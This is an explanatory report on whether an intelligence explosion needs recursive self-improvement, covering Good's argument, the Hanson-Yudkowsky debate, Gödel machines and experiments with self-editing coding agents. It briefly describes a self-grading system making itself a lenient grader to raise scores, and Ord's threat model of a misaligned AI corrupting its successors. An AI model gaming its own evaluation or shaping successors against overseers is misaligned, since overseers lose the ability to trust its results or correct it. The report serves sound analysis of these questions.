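# Does an intelligence explosion require recursive self-improvement, and could economic value alone produce one?

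## The question and the terms it turns on

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI) to far beyond human level. The usual account of how one could start is recursive self-improvement, in which better AI systems help to build still better ones and the gains accumulate. According to an old argument, an AI able to inspect and rewrite its own code might become enormously more effective at pursuing its goals, while an AI that merely earned money for its owners would do little to change the course of events. Some economists reject the second claim because they think that machines doing most of the world's work could bring explosive growth by themselves. Sceptics doubt both claims. Much of the disagreement is about the meaning of terms that date back to one short argument from the 1960s.

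### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965.

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
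4. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

There is a good argument for step 3. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to design something better than itself. Step 4 depends on more than Good stated. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) identifies one unstated assumption, that the process repeats, with the first AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and each being better than the last at AI research and everything else.

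Repetition alone does not produce an explosion, though. If each machine improved on its predecessor by half as much as the one before, the total gain would never reach twice the first step, however many machines followed. To close this gap, the philosopher David Chalmers added a premise in *The Singularity* (2010) called the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the same issue in terms of investment in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), asking what returns a system gets when it reinvests its thinking in producing better thinkers. Good's four steps do not specify those returns, which have to be studied through measurement and the growth equations that economists have since written down.

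Good had told a fuller version of the story a few years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He imagined engineers first building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a small percentage more, a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed the date would be 1978. Good brought in self-modification only to deal with a selfish machine that might not want to design its own replacement. People could let such a machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

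So Good's main route to an explosion was for machines to design better successors. Chalmers stayed close to this, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent machines in turn, but some later summaries shifted the emphasis. For example, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues credited Good with proposing that machines would become smart enough "to make themselves smarter", which is a narrower idea than designing a better machine.

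All of these versions include the feedback loop in the definition of an intelligence explosion. They are fine as descriptions of a mechanism, but they can't help us ask whether the mechanism is *necessary*, because they already assume it is. Suppose that human researchers, with no help from AI, found a few training methods that took AI within one year from the ability of a competent clerk to far beyond that of any scientist. Under a definition that includes the loop, this would not be an intelligence explosion, even though the world would have to deal with the same machines as if a feedback loop had produced them.

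This report therefore uses "intelligence explosion" to mean only the outcome, a rapid rise in AI capability to far beyond human level, however it comes about. Good's 1962 essay offers some precedent. A note defines "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", with no mention of a loop, and he added that if machines had a ceiling, the best hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred human geniuses. The outcome definition is vague, since there is no agreed threshold for "rapid" or "far beyond".

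### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

In the narrow sense of recursive self-improvement, or self-rewriting, one system inspects and changes its own code or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network). *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the terms used since Good, and the narrow sense dominates the entries from 2007. That year, Stephen Omohundro described a system that understands its own behaviour and changes itself, and Yudkowsky described a "seed AI" designed for self-understanding and self-modification.

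Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, pointed out that after enough rewrites almost none of the original program would remain, which makes it unclear what "self" has improved. He suggested avoiding the question by reading the abbreviation RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement". He also required that the system get better at improving itself, so engineering a faster kind of memory would count, but buying more memory of a kind already on sale would not.

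The broad sense covers any process in which better AI systems are used to build still better ones, with or without human help. Ord uses the term this way. He explicitly includes cases where humans still do almost all the work or none of it, where an AI edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and even where the gains soon fizzle out. From here on, this report uses "recursive self-improvement" in the broad sense and "self-rewriting" for the narrow case.

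The forum post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* makes much the same distinction, calling the two kinds "easy" and "hard". The easy kind would be one GPT model training the next from scratch, while the hard kind would be a model changing its own architecture and somehow keeping all its memories and goals. The author suspects that the hard kind may be impossible with neural networks. One commenter objected that a "new version of itself" sounds a lot like a successor, and the objection has some merit.

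How much of the development work people still do is a separate question from whether the AI edits itself, though writers often confuse the two. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reserves "recursive self-improvement" for an AI that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. This definition sets a very high bar for autonomy but doesn't require the AI to edit itself, since it could build a successor from scratch without changing its own code or weights.

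Anthropic also provides an example of an apparent disagreement that may only be about definitions. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company saw signs of AI helping to speed up AI research and development, a process Axios called recursive self-improvement. A month later, Anthropic wrote of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." Both statements can be true, because the first refers to AI that contributes to its successors and the second to AI that needs nobody else to build them. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, has separated a "prosaic" version (a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories) from a "maximalist" one (an AI that designs its successor autonomously).

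Other sources also differ on what counts as recursive self-improvement. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, and by that standard any laboratory whose models write training code qualifies. Der Spiegel (2026) quoted a researcher named Yang, who considered Anthropic's statement that AI writes more than 80 percent of its code and concluded that this was not yet true recursive self-improvement, because people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve and the AI is not good enough at judging its own results.

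Researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, found a third use of the term. In a note on the economics of the subject, METR (2026) lists writers who apply it to any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement, others who require full autonomy, and at least one who reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The researchers abandoned it as a technical term and asked instead how strong the feedback is. That seems the right question for forecasting, but it leaves open which kind of change to the AI produces the feedback, and the old argument about self-rewriting depends on that.

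### What an AI would be rewriting

Only some parts of present-day AI systems are programs in the ordinary sense, so these systems don't fit very well with the natural picture of an AI as a program whose intelligence is contained in its code and can be changed by editing that code.

Engineers start with training code, a readable program that defines a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers), feeds it data, and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the outputs. The final numbers are the weights. A large model has many billions of them. Nobody writes them by hand, and an engineer can learn almost nothing about what a single weight does by looking at it.

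A language model on its own only produces text. To put it to work, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The scaffold can follow the model's text to open a file or run code, then return the result to the model for another try. Training and running a model both use computing power, which means specialised chips and the electricity to run them.

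"Rewriting its own code" could refer to several different acts. Editing the scaffold takes effect as soon as the program restarts, but leaves the weights unchanged. Editing the weights means, in practice, further training, because neither people nor present models understand them well enough to rewrite them directly. Editing the training code doesn't change the system that made the edit. It affects only the next model, after somebody supplies the computing power for a new training run, so it is closer to building a successor than to self-rewriting.

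### Optimisers, economic value and three claims

An optimiser is a system that steers outcomes towards a goal, as a homing missile does. It need not be conscious or want anything. Good considered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel no pleasure or pain, and replied in part that homing missiles behave as if they had motives.

An optimiser is more effective the less likely its result would be by chance, which theorists measure in bits, and the fewer resources it uses. For example, a delivery round with thirty stops has more than 10^32 possible orders, and almost all of them waste a lot of fuel, so a program that finds one of the very shortest has done something extremely unlikely to happen by chance. If it needs one second on a laptop, it is a better optimiser than a program that needs a week on a supercomputer to find the same route. Yampolskiy, who follows Yudkowsky,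 similarly credits a system with optimisation power when it can hit non-trivial targets in a large space of possibilities.

Economic value is what buyers gain from a system's output. People usually approximate it by revenue, cost savings, or the addition to gross domestic product (GDP), but each can miss much of it. If a haulier pays $100 a month for the route planner and saves $1,000, the seller's revenue is only a tenth of the saving. The value also depends on conditions outside the program. If there were no parcels to deliver, the planner would be worth nothing, even though it could still optimise routes as well as before.

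Good drew a version of this contrast in 1962. He wrote that if machines never became ultraintelligent, people would "have to be satisfied with machines that are merely fantastically useful". Such machines would combine a modicum of intelligence with an immense memory. He expected them to transform scientific research and trading methods, translate languages, and write rather uninspired music and poetry. Good considered this outcome disappointing, though a modern investor might disagree.

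The old argument then comes apart into these claims:

- Self-rewriting would make an AI a much better optimiser.
- Creating economic value would not.
- Cross-domain generality, the ability to perform well in many unlike fields, including ones the system was not built for, decides how much either of them matters.

None of them follows from the definitions. Skill at route planning is different from revenue, but revenue can pay for chips and researchers, which might lead to a better route planner. Good's ultraintelligent machine is general by definition, since it beats people at *every* intellectual activity, and machine design is one of those activities. But the loop uses only machine design. A system that was superb at AI research and useless at everything else would satisfy step 3, provided that such a narrow specialist can do AI research well.

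### What would count as a game-changer

People who say that self-rewriting would be a game-changer, or that a profitable AI would not be, rarely say what kind of change they mean. There are at least three possibilities.

One is economic growth. Cunningham's survey collects several of the numbers economists have proposed. In 2021, William Nordhaus put the threshold for an economic "singularity" at growth of 20 percent a year, and Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year in gross world product. At 30 percent, the world economy would double in a little over two and a half years. In 2008, Robin Hanson wrote that it was doubling about every 15 years, and he thought the arrival of the right machines could cut that to between a week and a month.

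Another is the pace of AI progress itself. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, also in Cunningham's survey, describe a scenario in which software advances alone compress several years of AI progress into one. This could happen inside a few companies while GDP barely changed, at least for a time.

The last is who or what holds power. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival only a few months behind, making a winner-take-all result more likely. He also warns that a single AI with the wrong goals might corrupt every system that came after it. In 1962, Good worried about rival machines and wanted there eventually to be only one, under the control of the United Nations. These concerns don't depend on how fast the economy is growing. Growth of 30 percent a year might leave no single winner if it were spread over thousands of competing firms.

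Whether an intelligence explosion requires self-rewriting, and whether economic value alone could produce one, can depend on what "intelligence explosion" means. If it means a sharp rise in economic growth, the old view of which matters more may even be backwards. In a 2023 paper that Cunningham quotes, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek argue that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate by itself, whereas automating research would speed up that change but might not produce it alone. Someone concerned with control over the most capable AI could accept this and still worry far more about automated research than about automated production.

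## How rewriting its own code could make a system a better optimiser

The fullest case that self-rewriting would make an AI a much better optimiser dates from late 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in a series of blog posts whether a single AI could suddenly become far more capable than everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" was Yudkowsky's word for such a rise, over weeks or even hours.

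### Layers of design

When an engineer designs a bridge, much of what makes the design good was in place long before she started. Yudkowsky divided it into levels:

1. The object level is the particular problem, here the bridge.
2. Knowledge includes how gravity works and how much weight steel will bear.
3. Metaknowledge consists of discoveries about how to make discoveries, such as science and mathematics.
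4. The cognitive level is the brain's own algorithms, which recognise, remember and come up with ideas in ways the engineer can't observe.
5. The metacognitive level is whatever built those algorithms. For people, that is natural selection.

An improvement further down the list has wider effects. A better bridge helps the people who cross that river, while a better scientific method helps with every later bridge and most other things.

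Nearly all human progress has taken place on the first three levels. Farming fed more people, some of whom could specialise in inventing things, and science made inventing more systematic. But these advances did not improve the brain itself, which stayed roughly as natural selection had left it ten thousand years ago. In Yudkowsky's summary, steady natural selection improved brains at a linear or mildly accelerating pace, and those fairly constant brains then improved knowledge and technology exponentially or slightly faster.

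Suppose somebody asks a very capable AI to write a chess program. It would use its knowledge and algorithms much as a human programmer would. Then somebody asks it for a better way of storing and retrieving memories than algorithm X. This is also a programming task, but the AI uses X itself. If it finds a better algorithm, it can install it in its own code and do every later task better, including finding the next improvement. The AI would then be improving its own mental algorithms, as natural selection improved those of humans.

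Yudkowsky thought that the speed of any search for good designs depends on how many good opportunities lie nearby, how many resources the searcher has, and how efficiently it uses them. Money can buy resources, such as a faster computer for the route planner. Redesigning the planner makes it more efficient, so it can find equally short routes on the old laptop. If a system redesigns itself, the next redesign should also be easier.

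Yudkowsky's "seed AI" was meant to improve by rewriting its own code, but he expected a young AI to stall almost immediately without help. Human programmers would have to help it improve until its own improvements were large enough to lead to further ones.

### Why he expected a stall or a runaway

What happens after that point depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron leads to 0.9994 more on average but keeps growing if each leads to 1.0006 more, even though the underlying physics is almost identical. He argued that a self-improving process "should either flatline or blow up", because progress at a comfortable human pace would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns.

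He also had some evidence that returns would not diminish too fast. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, so human intelligence did not take a hundred times the hardware of a chimpanzee's. Each step also did not take vastly longer than the last. The move from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not need ten times as long as the move from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If natural selection, which works without understanding, hit no barrier on the way to human intelligence, it would be strange for an intelligent designer to hit one just above that level.

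The case for feedback is stronger than the case that only two outcomes are possible. The comparison with neutrons assumes that the ratio stays about the same from one round to the next. If a program made its easiest improvements first, the ratio would fall, and the program could grow explosively for several rounds and then improve slowly for years. How fast returns on reinvestment fall is an empirical question. The fossil record also covers only one lineage and stops at the human level, where the dispute starts. Yudkowsky allowed that selection for better brains may have intensified among our ancestors, which would hide some diminishing returns. He also conceded that design by an intelligent system might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not, and he doubted that anyone could write equations that accurately describe a self-improving AI.

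### A compiler that optimises itself

A compiler translates the code that people write into instructions a processor can run, and an optimising compiler also makes the resulting program run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, its developers can run it on its own source code. This produces very little improvement, even though it seems like the purest form of self-rewriting.

But an optimising compiler must not change what a program does, so a compiler that has optimised itself applies exactly the same optimisations as before, only faster. If it compiles its own source code again, it produces another copy of itself. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this as a test. They have GCC compile itself several times, and if the last two copies differ, they know there is a bug.

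Yudkowsky noticed an exception. If the compiler has more possible optimisations to try than it has time for, and stops at a deadline, a faster version would get through more of them. Suppose the first pass makes it 20% faster and the gain is proportional to the amount of searching, an assumption he admitted was unrealistic. The second pass then searches 1.2 times as much, which gives a speed-up of 20% × 1.2 = 24% over the original. The third gives 20% × 1.24 = 24.8%. If *s* is the speed-up after one pass, the speed-up after the next is 0.2 × (1 + *s*). This settles where *s* = 0.2 × (1 + *s*), at *s* = 0.25, so the compiler never becomes more than 25% faster than the original, however many times it runs on itself.

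Each extra gain in the compiler's speed is a fifth of the one before: 20 percentage points, then 4, then 0.8. Yudkowsky called this ratio *k*, after the multiplication factor in a nuclear reactor. For *k* below 1, the total gain is *k*/(1 − *k*), so a compiler with a *k* of 0.5 would end up twice as fast, and one with a *k* of 0.9 ten times as fast. If *k* is 1 or above, the gains in this formula add up without limit. Yampolskiy's version is more pessimistic, with a gain of perhaps 20% on the first application, 3% on the second, and soon nothing. Both sets of numbers are illustrations, not measurements of a real compiler.

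A system that rewrites its own code will keep improving only if its changes make it better at finding new changes, not just faster at working through an old list. A compiler that could work out what a program was for, and replace its whole method with a better one, would have far more improvements to find. Enough improvements must also remain within reach, and each must help enough with finding the next. EURISKO, a program from the 1980s, could revise even its rules for revising rules, but it still stopped making progress.

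### Hanson's objection from ordinary tools

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. Better tools can help toolmakers make better tools, and sometimes a set of tools improves together especially quickly. UberTool plans to put its own tools through such a burst of mutual improvement in secret, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such bursts usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

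Hanson also had a real example in the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to augment human intellect. Engelbart's team set about building tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse shown in public. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, the team dispersed, and its tools never seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson argued that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if UberTool is implausible, a small team of AI minds should be any different.

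Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart could not change the brain itself. Suppose Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing was fighting with the typewriter. He would expect a word processor to make people 20% more productive, but the real gain would be 2%, because the hard part is having good ideas. A team that makes only 1% of the technical progress it depends on also gets just 0.5% more progress from a 50% rise in its own productivity. As Yudkowsky put it, "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice entirely on its own". The result might have been different if each click had raised the user's IQ by a point.

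Hanson still objected, pointing out that many important innovations had opened up new things for people to change deliberately, and asking why only changes to mental architecture should be called "recursive". Yudkowsky answered that the only productivity gains that matter here are those that go into making still better tools, and that an AI rewriting its own algorithms involves a different type of feedback from anything in the historical trends. Hanson thought that whether the feedback was different was the point in dispute, since one can describe almost any new development as either unprecedented or another case of something familiar.

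Yudkowsky explains well why Engelbart failed, but his explanation does not show that redesigning the cognitive level would bring large gains, because there is no known example of a thinker doing it. In a 2010 post, Hanson gave a reason to doubt such gains by comparing minds to cities. Nobody expects a brilliant theory of urban design to make one city vastly better than all the others, because cities work well by getting lots of interdependent details right. If minds are like that, an AI with full access to its own code would still have to improve bit by bit.

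The reply also doesn't support self-rewriting in particular. Engelbart's bottleneck was that people had to supply nearly all the thinking. Yudkowsky said the outcome would be different if the tool were itself a mind and could take over more and more of the world's intellectual labour. But an AI could do that without editing itself. Thousands of copies of an unchanged AI could do the research for a successor, which would remove the bottleneck just as well.

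### The Gödel machine and its proofs

A system that rewrites itself can also make itself worse. If it damages the part that judges proposed changes, it may then approve more harmful changes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a design to avoid this, called the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility.

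It works roughly like this:

1. The designers supply a utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes. Expected utility is the average score, weighted by how probable each outcome is.
2. They also supply axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its starting code and whatever they know about its environment.
3. One part of the program gets on with ordinary tasks, while another searches systematically through possible proofs.
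4. The search is for a proof that switching to some new code now would give a higher expected utility than leaving the present code running.
5. When the machine finds such a proof, it installs the new code, which may include a new proof searcher.

Step 4 requires a proof that the rewrite is better than leaving the present code running, which would continue to search and might find a better rewrite later. This rules out a change that brings a quick gain but blocks a larger one. If the axioms are true, every change the machine makes has higher expected utility than waiting. A change can still turn out badly by chance, and if the axioms describe the world wrongly, the guarantee is worth very little.

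A machine that must prove a rewrite is better before adopting it may never change. Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with methods that consider all possible programs up to some length and select one that provably does better, and he judges the approach infeasible in practice. Even at a length of only 125 characters, there are more than 10^300 possible programs, and the machine would also have to search for proofs about them.

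Most useful changes have no proof to find, so faster computers would not solve the whole problem. Whether a new memory algorithm is better depends on what the system will need to remember, and the axioms are unlikely to settle that. Engineers routinely adopt new methods on the basis of some tests and a plausible explanation of why they work. Gödel's theorems also show that any consistent formal system that can handle ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so there may be improvements that the machine can never accept. Such a system can't prove its own consistency either, which makes it hard for the machine to justify relying on a successor that uses the same rules of proof.

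Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, whose work Yampolskiy surveys, took the opposite approach. They argued that a system that programs itself has to do so by experiment because no other way is tractable.

### Testing whether a change is an improvement

Experiments work well for narrow programs. Developers can test a new version of the route planner by running the old and new versions on a thousand past delivery rounds and comparing the routes. They can test a new chess program by having it play the old one.

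General ability is much harder to test. As Yampolskiy points out, an improvement in one area may come with a decline in another, which makes it difficult to say whether the new version is better overall. For example, a rewrite might make an AI somewhat better at writing code but slightly worse at noticing its own mistakes. A test would show the improvement right away, but the decline might take months to cause any trouble. Yampolskiy suggests approximating general intelligence with IQ tests suited to machines. That would help, but any test has a finite list of tasks, and general ability extends to tasks nobody thought to include.

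Small improvements also take a lot of testing to detect. If a rewrite raises the share of test tasks an AI solves from 50% to 51%, each version would have to attempt about 20,000 independent tasks for the difference to stand out from chance by the usual margin of two standard errors. (The number is lower if both versions attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones.) That is practical if a task takes a second, but the ability that matters most for the loop is doing AI research, where one task can take weeks. And if the system tries a hundred useless changes and accepts any that passes a 5% significance threshold, it will accept about five of them.

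A system that grades its own work could raise its scores by adopting an edit that only makes it a more lenient grader. People can prevent this by keeping a fixed test outside the system's reach. But then the system cannot improve the test, and the original appeal of self-rewriting was that no layer would stay fixed. A rewrite that made the system better in some way the test doesn't measure would also appear to have achieved nothing.

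Improvement by experiment is still possible, and human engineers manage it despite the same difficulties. But an AI with complete access to its own code could still improve slowly, because it would spend most of its time finding out which changes worked. Yampolskiy considers it an open problem whether a system of *any* ability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

### How neural networks change the argument

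Yudkowsky's example depends on algorithm X being a piece of code that the AI can find, read and replace. A neural network usually has no such piece. The code that defines and trains a basic language model fits in several hundred lines, but it only describes how the network learns. Whatever method the model uses to recall a name from three pages earlier is somewhere in the weights.

The training code is a little like source code, with the weights as the compiled program, but most of what ends up in the weights comes from the data. An AI could therefore understand every line of its training code and still know very little about how it thinks. Much like a person, it would be unable to observe most of its own thinking. A language model asked how it adds two numbers may describe the method taught in schools, whether or not its weights use that method.

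So it matters a lot which part the AI edits. The scaffold is the easiest, because an AI can read it, change it, test the result within minutes and restore the old version if something breaks. Many recent self-editing agents work this way. But a scaffold contains mostly metaknowledge, such as instructions to check each answer or break a problem into parts. An AI that edits its scaffold is therefore in roughly the same position as Engelbart, improving the tools around a mind that stays the same, although a scaffold can also do things no word processor could, such as setting fifty copies of the model to work on one problem.

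Editing the weights does change the system at the cognitive level, but it is hard to know what to edit. The same weights take part in many different tasks, so a change that helps with one can harm another unnoticed, which makes testing about as difficult as it can be. Further training has such side effects too, but it includes a procedure for calculating which way to adjust every weight at once. A future AI might learn to predict the effects of editing weights by hand, but it would still have to run the edited network to check its predictions, and with that testing included, ordinary training may well take less computation. Proving that an edit is an improvement, as a Gödel machine would, seems hopeless because nobody can state formally what billions of weights are supposed to do.

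The training code is the closest match to what Yudkowsky had in mind. A better learning rule could improve everything the next model does, including its AI research, and the code is short enough to reason about. A change can be tested with fairly little compute by training two small networks, one with the change and one without, and comparing how well they predict text that neither has seen. But a gain in small networks may disappear in large ones, and predicting text well is only a rough guide to being good at research. The full test is a full training run, which produces a successor.

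In the 2008 argument, a single edit could be both deep and almost instant, because the AI would be "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM", the computer's working memory. An AI built on neural networks can change its scaffold many times a day, but the deepest changes have to wait for training. Making the training code run faster shortens the wait and allows more experiments, but this alone is closer to the compiler's kind of gain, because the network learns the same things sooner.

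## What self-editing systems have achieved

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that edit parts of themselves, which provides some evidence on whether self-rewriting makes a better optimiser. The results depend heavily on what each system's makers allowed it to change.

### EURISKO

The best-known early example grew out of AM, the Automated Mathematician, a program written by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. AM created and altered short programs that stood for mathematical concepts, and it chose what to work on by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. According to Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, AM was limited because it could not find powerful new heuristics for the new fields it opened up.

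Lenat began work on EURISKO in 1976. Some of its heuristics were about using and changing heuristics, so the program could study rules of thumb much as AM had studied numbers. In *EURISKO*, a 1983 paper, Lenat wrote that this had seemed straightforward but turned out to be much more difficult, and that nothing good came out of it for the first five years. Things improved after Lenat himself, rather than the program, changed the language that represented the rules, which made them much simpler to create and modify.

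EURISKO's most famous success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes the 1981 national championship, in which players designed a fleet for no more than a trillion imaginary credits, with some fifty factors to settle for each ship. EURISKO won with a fleet of 96 ships, most of them stationary and lightly armoured with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, but in 1982 the program found that it could destroy its own ships and won again with much the same strategy. The organisers threatened to abolish the competition if EURISKO won a third time, and Lenat withdrew the program.

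These wins are good evidence that EURISKO could find designs that experienced players had missed. They are weaker evidence that it benefited from changing its own rules, because Lenat's original rules and an ordinary search through possible fleets might have been enough to win. Lenat kept the source code confidential during his lifetime, which made it hard for anyone else to compare the program's results with and without self-editing.

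*The Nature of Heuristics*, a report on the same research, partly explains why EURISKO ran out of improvements. According to the report, a discovery program needs a field where it can observe results automatically, and the best candidates are mathematics, programming and games. EURISKO could observe its own rules at work, but it also needed knowledge about each field it applied them to, which people had to enter by hand. Lenat found this so frustrating that he moved on to Cyc, a project to build a large store of knowledge.

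### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models arrive with much of the knowledge that Lenat had to enter by hand, including a great deal about programming. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system of coding agents that edit their own scaffold around a fixed model. It drops the Gödel machine's requirement of proof and tests each change instead. One round works like this:

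1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads a log of the parent failing a coding task and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it does well.
5. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

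If an agent solves a share *a* of its tasks and already has *n* working children, its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

If two agents have the same number of children, one that solves 50% of tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as the parent as one that solves 20%. An agent's first child halves its weight, which makes less explored agents more likely to be chosen.

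The agents could not change the model's weights, the archive, the rule for choosing parents, the step that used o1, or the tests. The starting agent was deliberately basic, with a command line and an editor that could only show or replace whole files. After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from Python projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

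The edits were sensible and fairly ordinary. They let agents view selected lines, replace a single passage, make several attempts at a task, and have a model pick the best one. Human engineers had already built OpenHands, a scaffold that scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 SWE-bench tasks. The self-editing system had roughly caught up with good open-source engineering, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that it fell short of the best closed-source agents.

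They also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here are from a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

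The third row is the most relevant to self-rewriting. There, the starting agent made every edit, so earlier improvements couldn't help with later ones, but the system still gained 19 points on SWE-bench. Letting improved agents do the editing added another 11 points. The archive mattered even more, because without it one bad edit made every later improvement harder. Bad edits were common, and even in the full system only 51.3% of new agents kept the basic ability to edit code.

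The full run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the versions without self-improvement or without an archive cost about $10,000 each. All three had the same number of rounds, but some of the 11 points may reflect the extra spending. With 200 tasks, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 7 points either way from chance alone.

The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked to make sure every task was solvable. But in February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. The experiment's sample was narrow too. Its 200 tasks came from only three software projects, and the first 60 came from two. The o1 model also had access to the official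 tests when it proposed improvements, although Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no hard-coded answers.

All this makes the 50% score hard to interpret as a measure of programming ability. The gain is more trustworthy because the first and last agents used the same model and faced the same tests, so both had access to any memorised solutions. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never encountered, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the starting agent's 20.0%.

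### Agents that edit how they improve

People wrote the part of the Darwin Gödel Machine that decided what to change, and they wrote it for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, removed this restriction by combining the agent that performs tasks and the agent that makes improvements into one program that could edit both. The model, the tasks and the scoring stayed fixed, as did the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

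On coding, this extra freedom brought no advantage. The new system's score on the 50 Polyglot tasks rose from 14% to 34%, slightly below the original Darwin Gödel Machine's 38%. The freedom helped more elsewhere. In predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, the new system reached 71%, while the original had a median score of zero. But the original scored 59% after people adapted it to the task by hand, which was not significantly different from 71% statistically.

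The most informative experiment tested whether skill at making improvements carried over to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues took agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, froze the part that makes improvements, and gave it 50 rounds to produce a good grader. The median gain was 63 percentage points, compared with zero for the starting agent. Transferring only the part that makes improvements gave 62 points, while transferring only the part that performs tasks gave 10. The evolved agents had started recording which changes worked and what to try next, and these habits helped in a field they had never worked in.

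So the system did get better at improving. But the starting grader scored zero because it failed to produce answers in the required format, so some of the 63 points came from learning to use that format. The advantage also faded over a longer run. After 200 rounds with self-editing allowed throughout, agents with transferred experience scored 64% and those starting from scratch scored 61%, a difference that was again not significant. When the system started from a strong human-designed grader, accuracy on the full benchmark rose only from 56.1% to 60.1%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

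Other successors are designed to base each edit on more information. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys, guides its search by the scores of a whole family of descendants instead of one agent's score. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent learn from its attempts at several tasks, or from how an agent on another branch handled the same task.

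Two more systems aim to reduce the cost of testing by not using task scores to guide self-editing. *SelfSearch* (2026) relies on the experience an agent gets from modifying itself, on the theory that diagnosing and repairing its own code is good practice for other programming. Its best agents gained up to 11.2 percentage points on one benchmark and 5.0 on SWE-bench Verified. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, combine useful mechanisms from several trial versions instead of selecting a single winner. If this approach proves reliable, it would ease one of the main constraints on self-editing, although people would still need a benchmark afterwards to find out whether the agent had improved.

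### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve applied a similar evolutionary search to programs other than the agent itself. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes how Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator runs and scores each version, and the better ones go into the prompts for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, so a person has already decided what counts as better.

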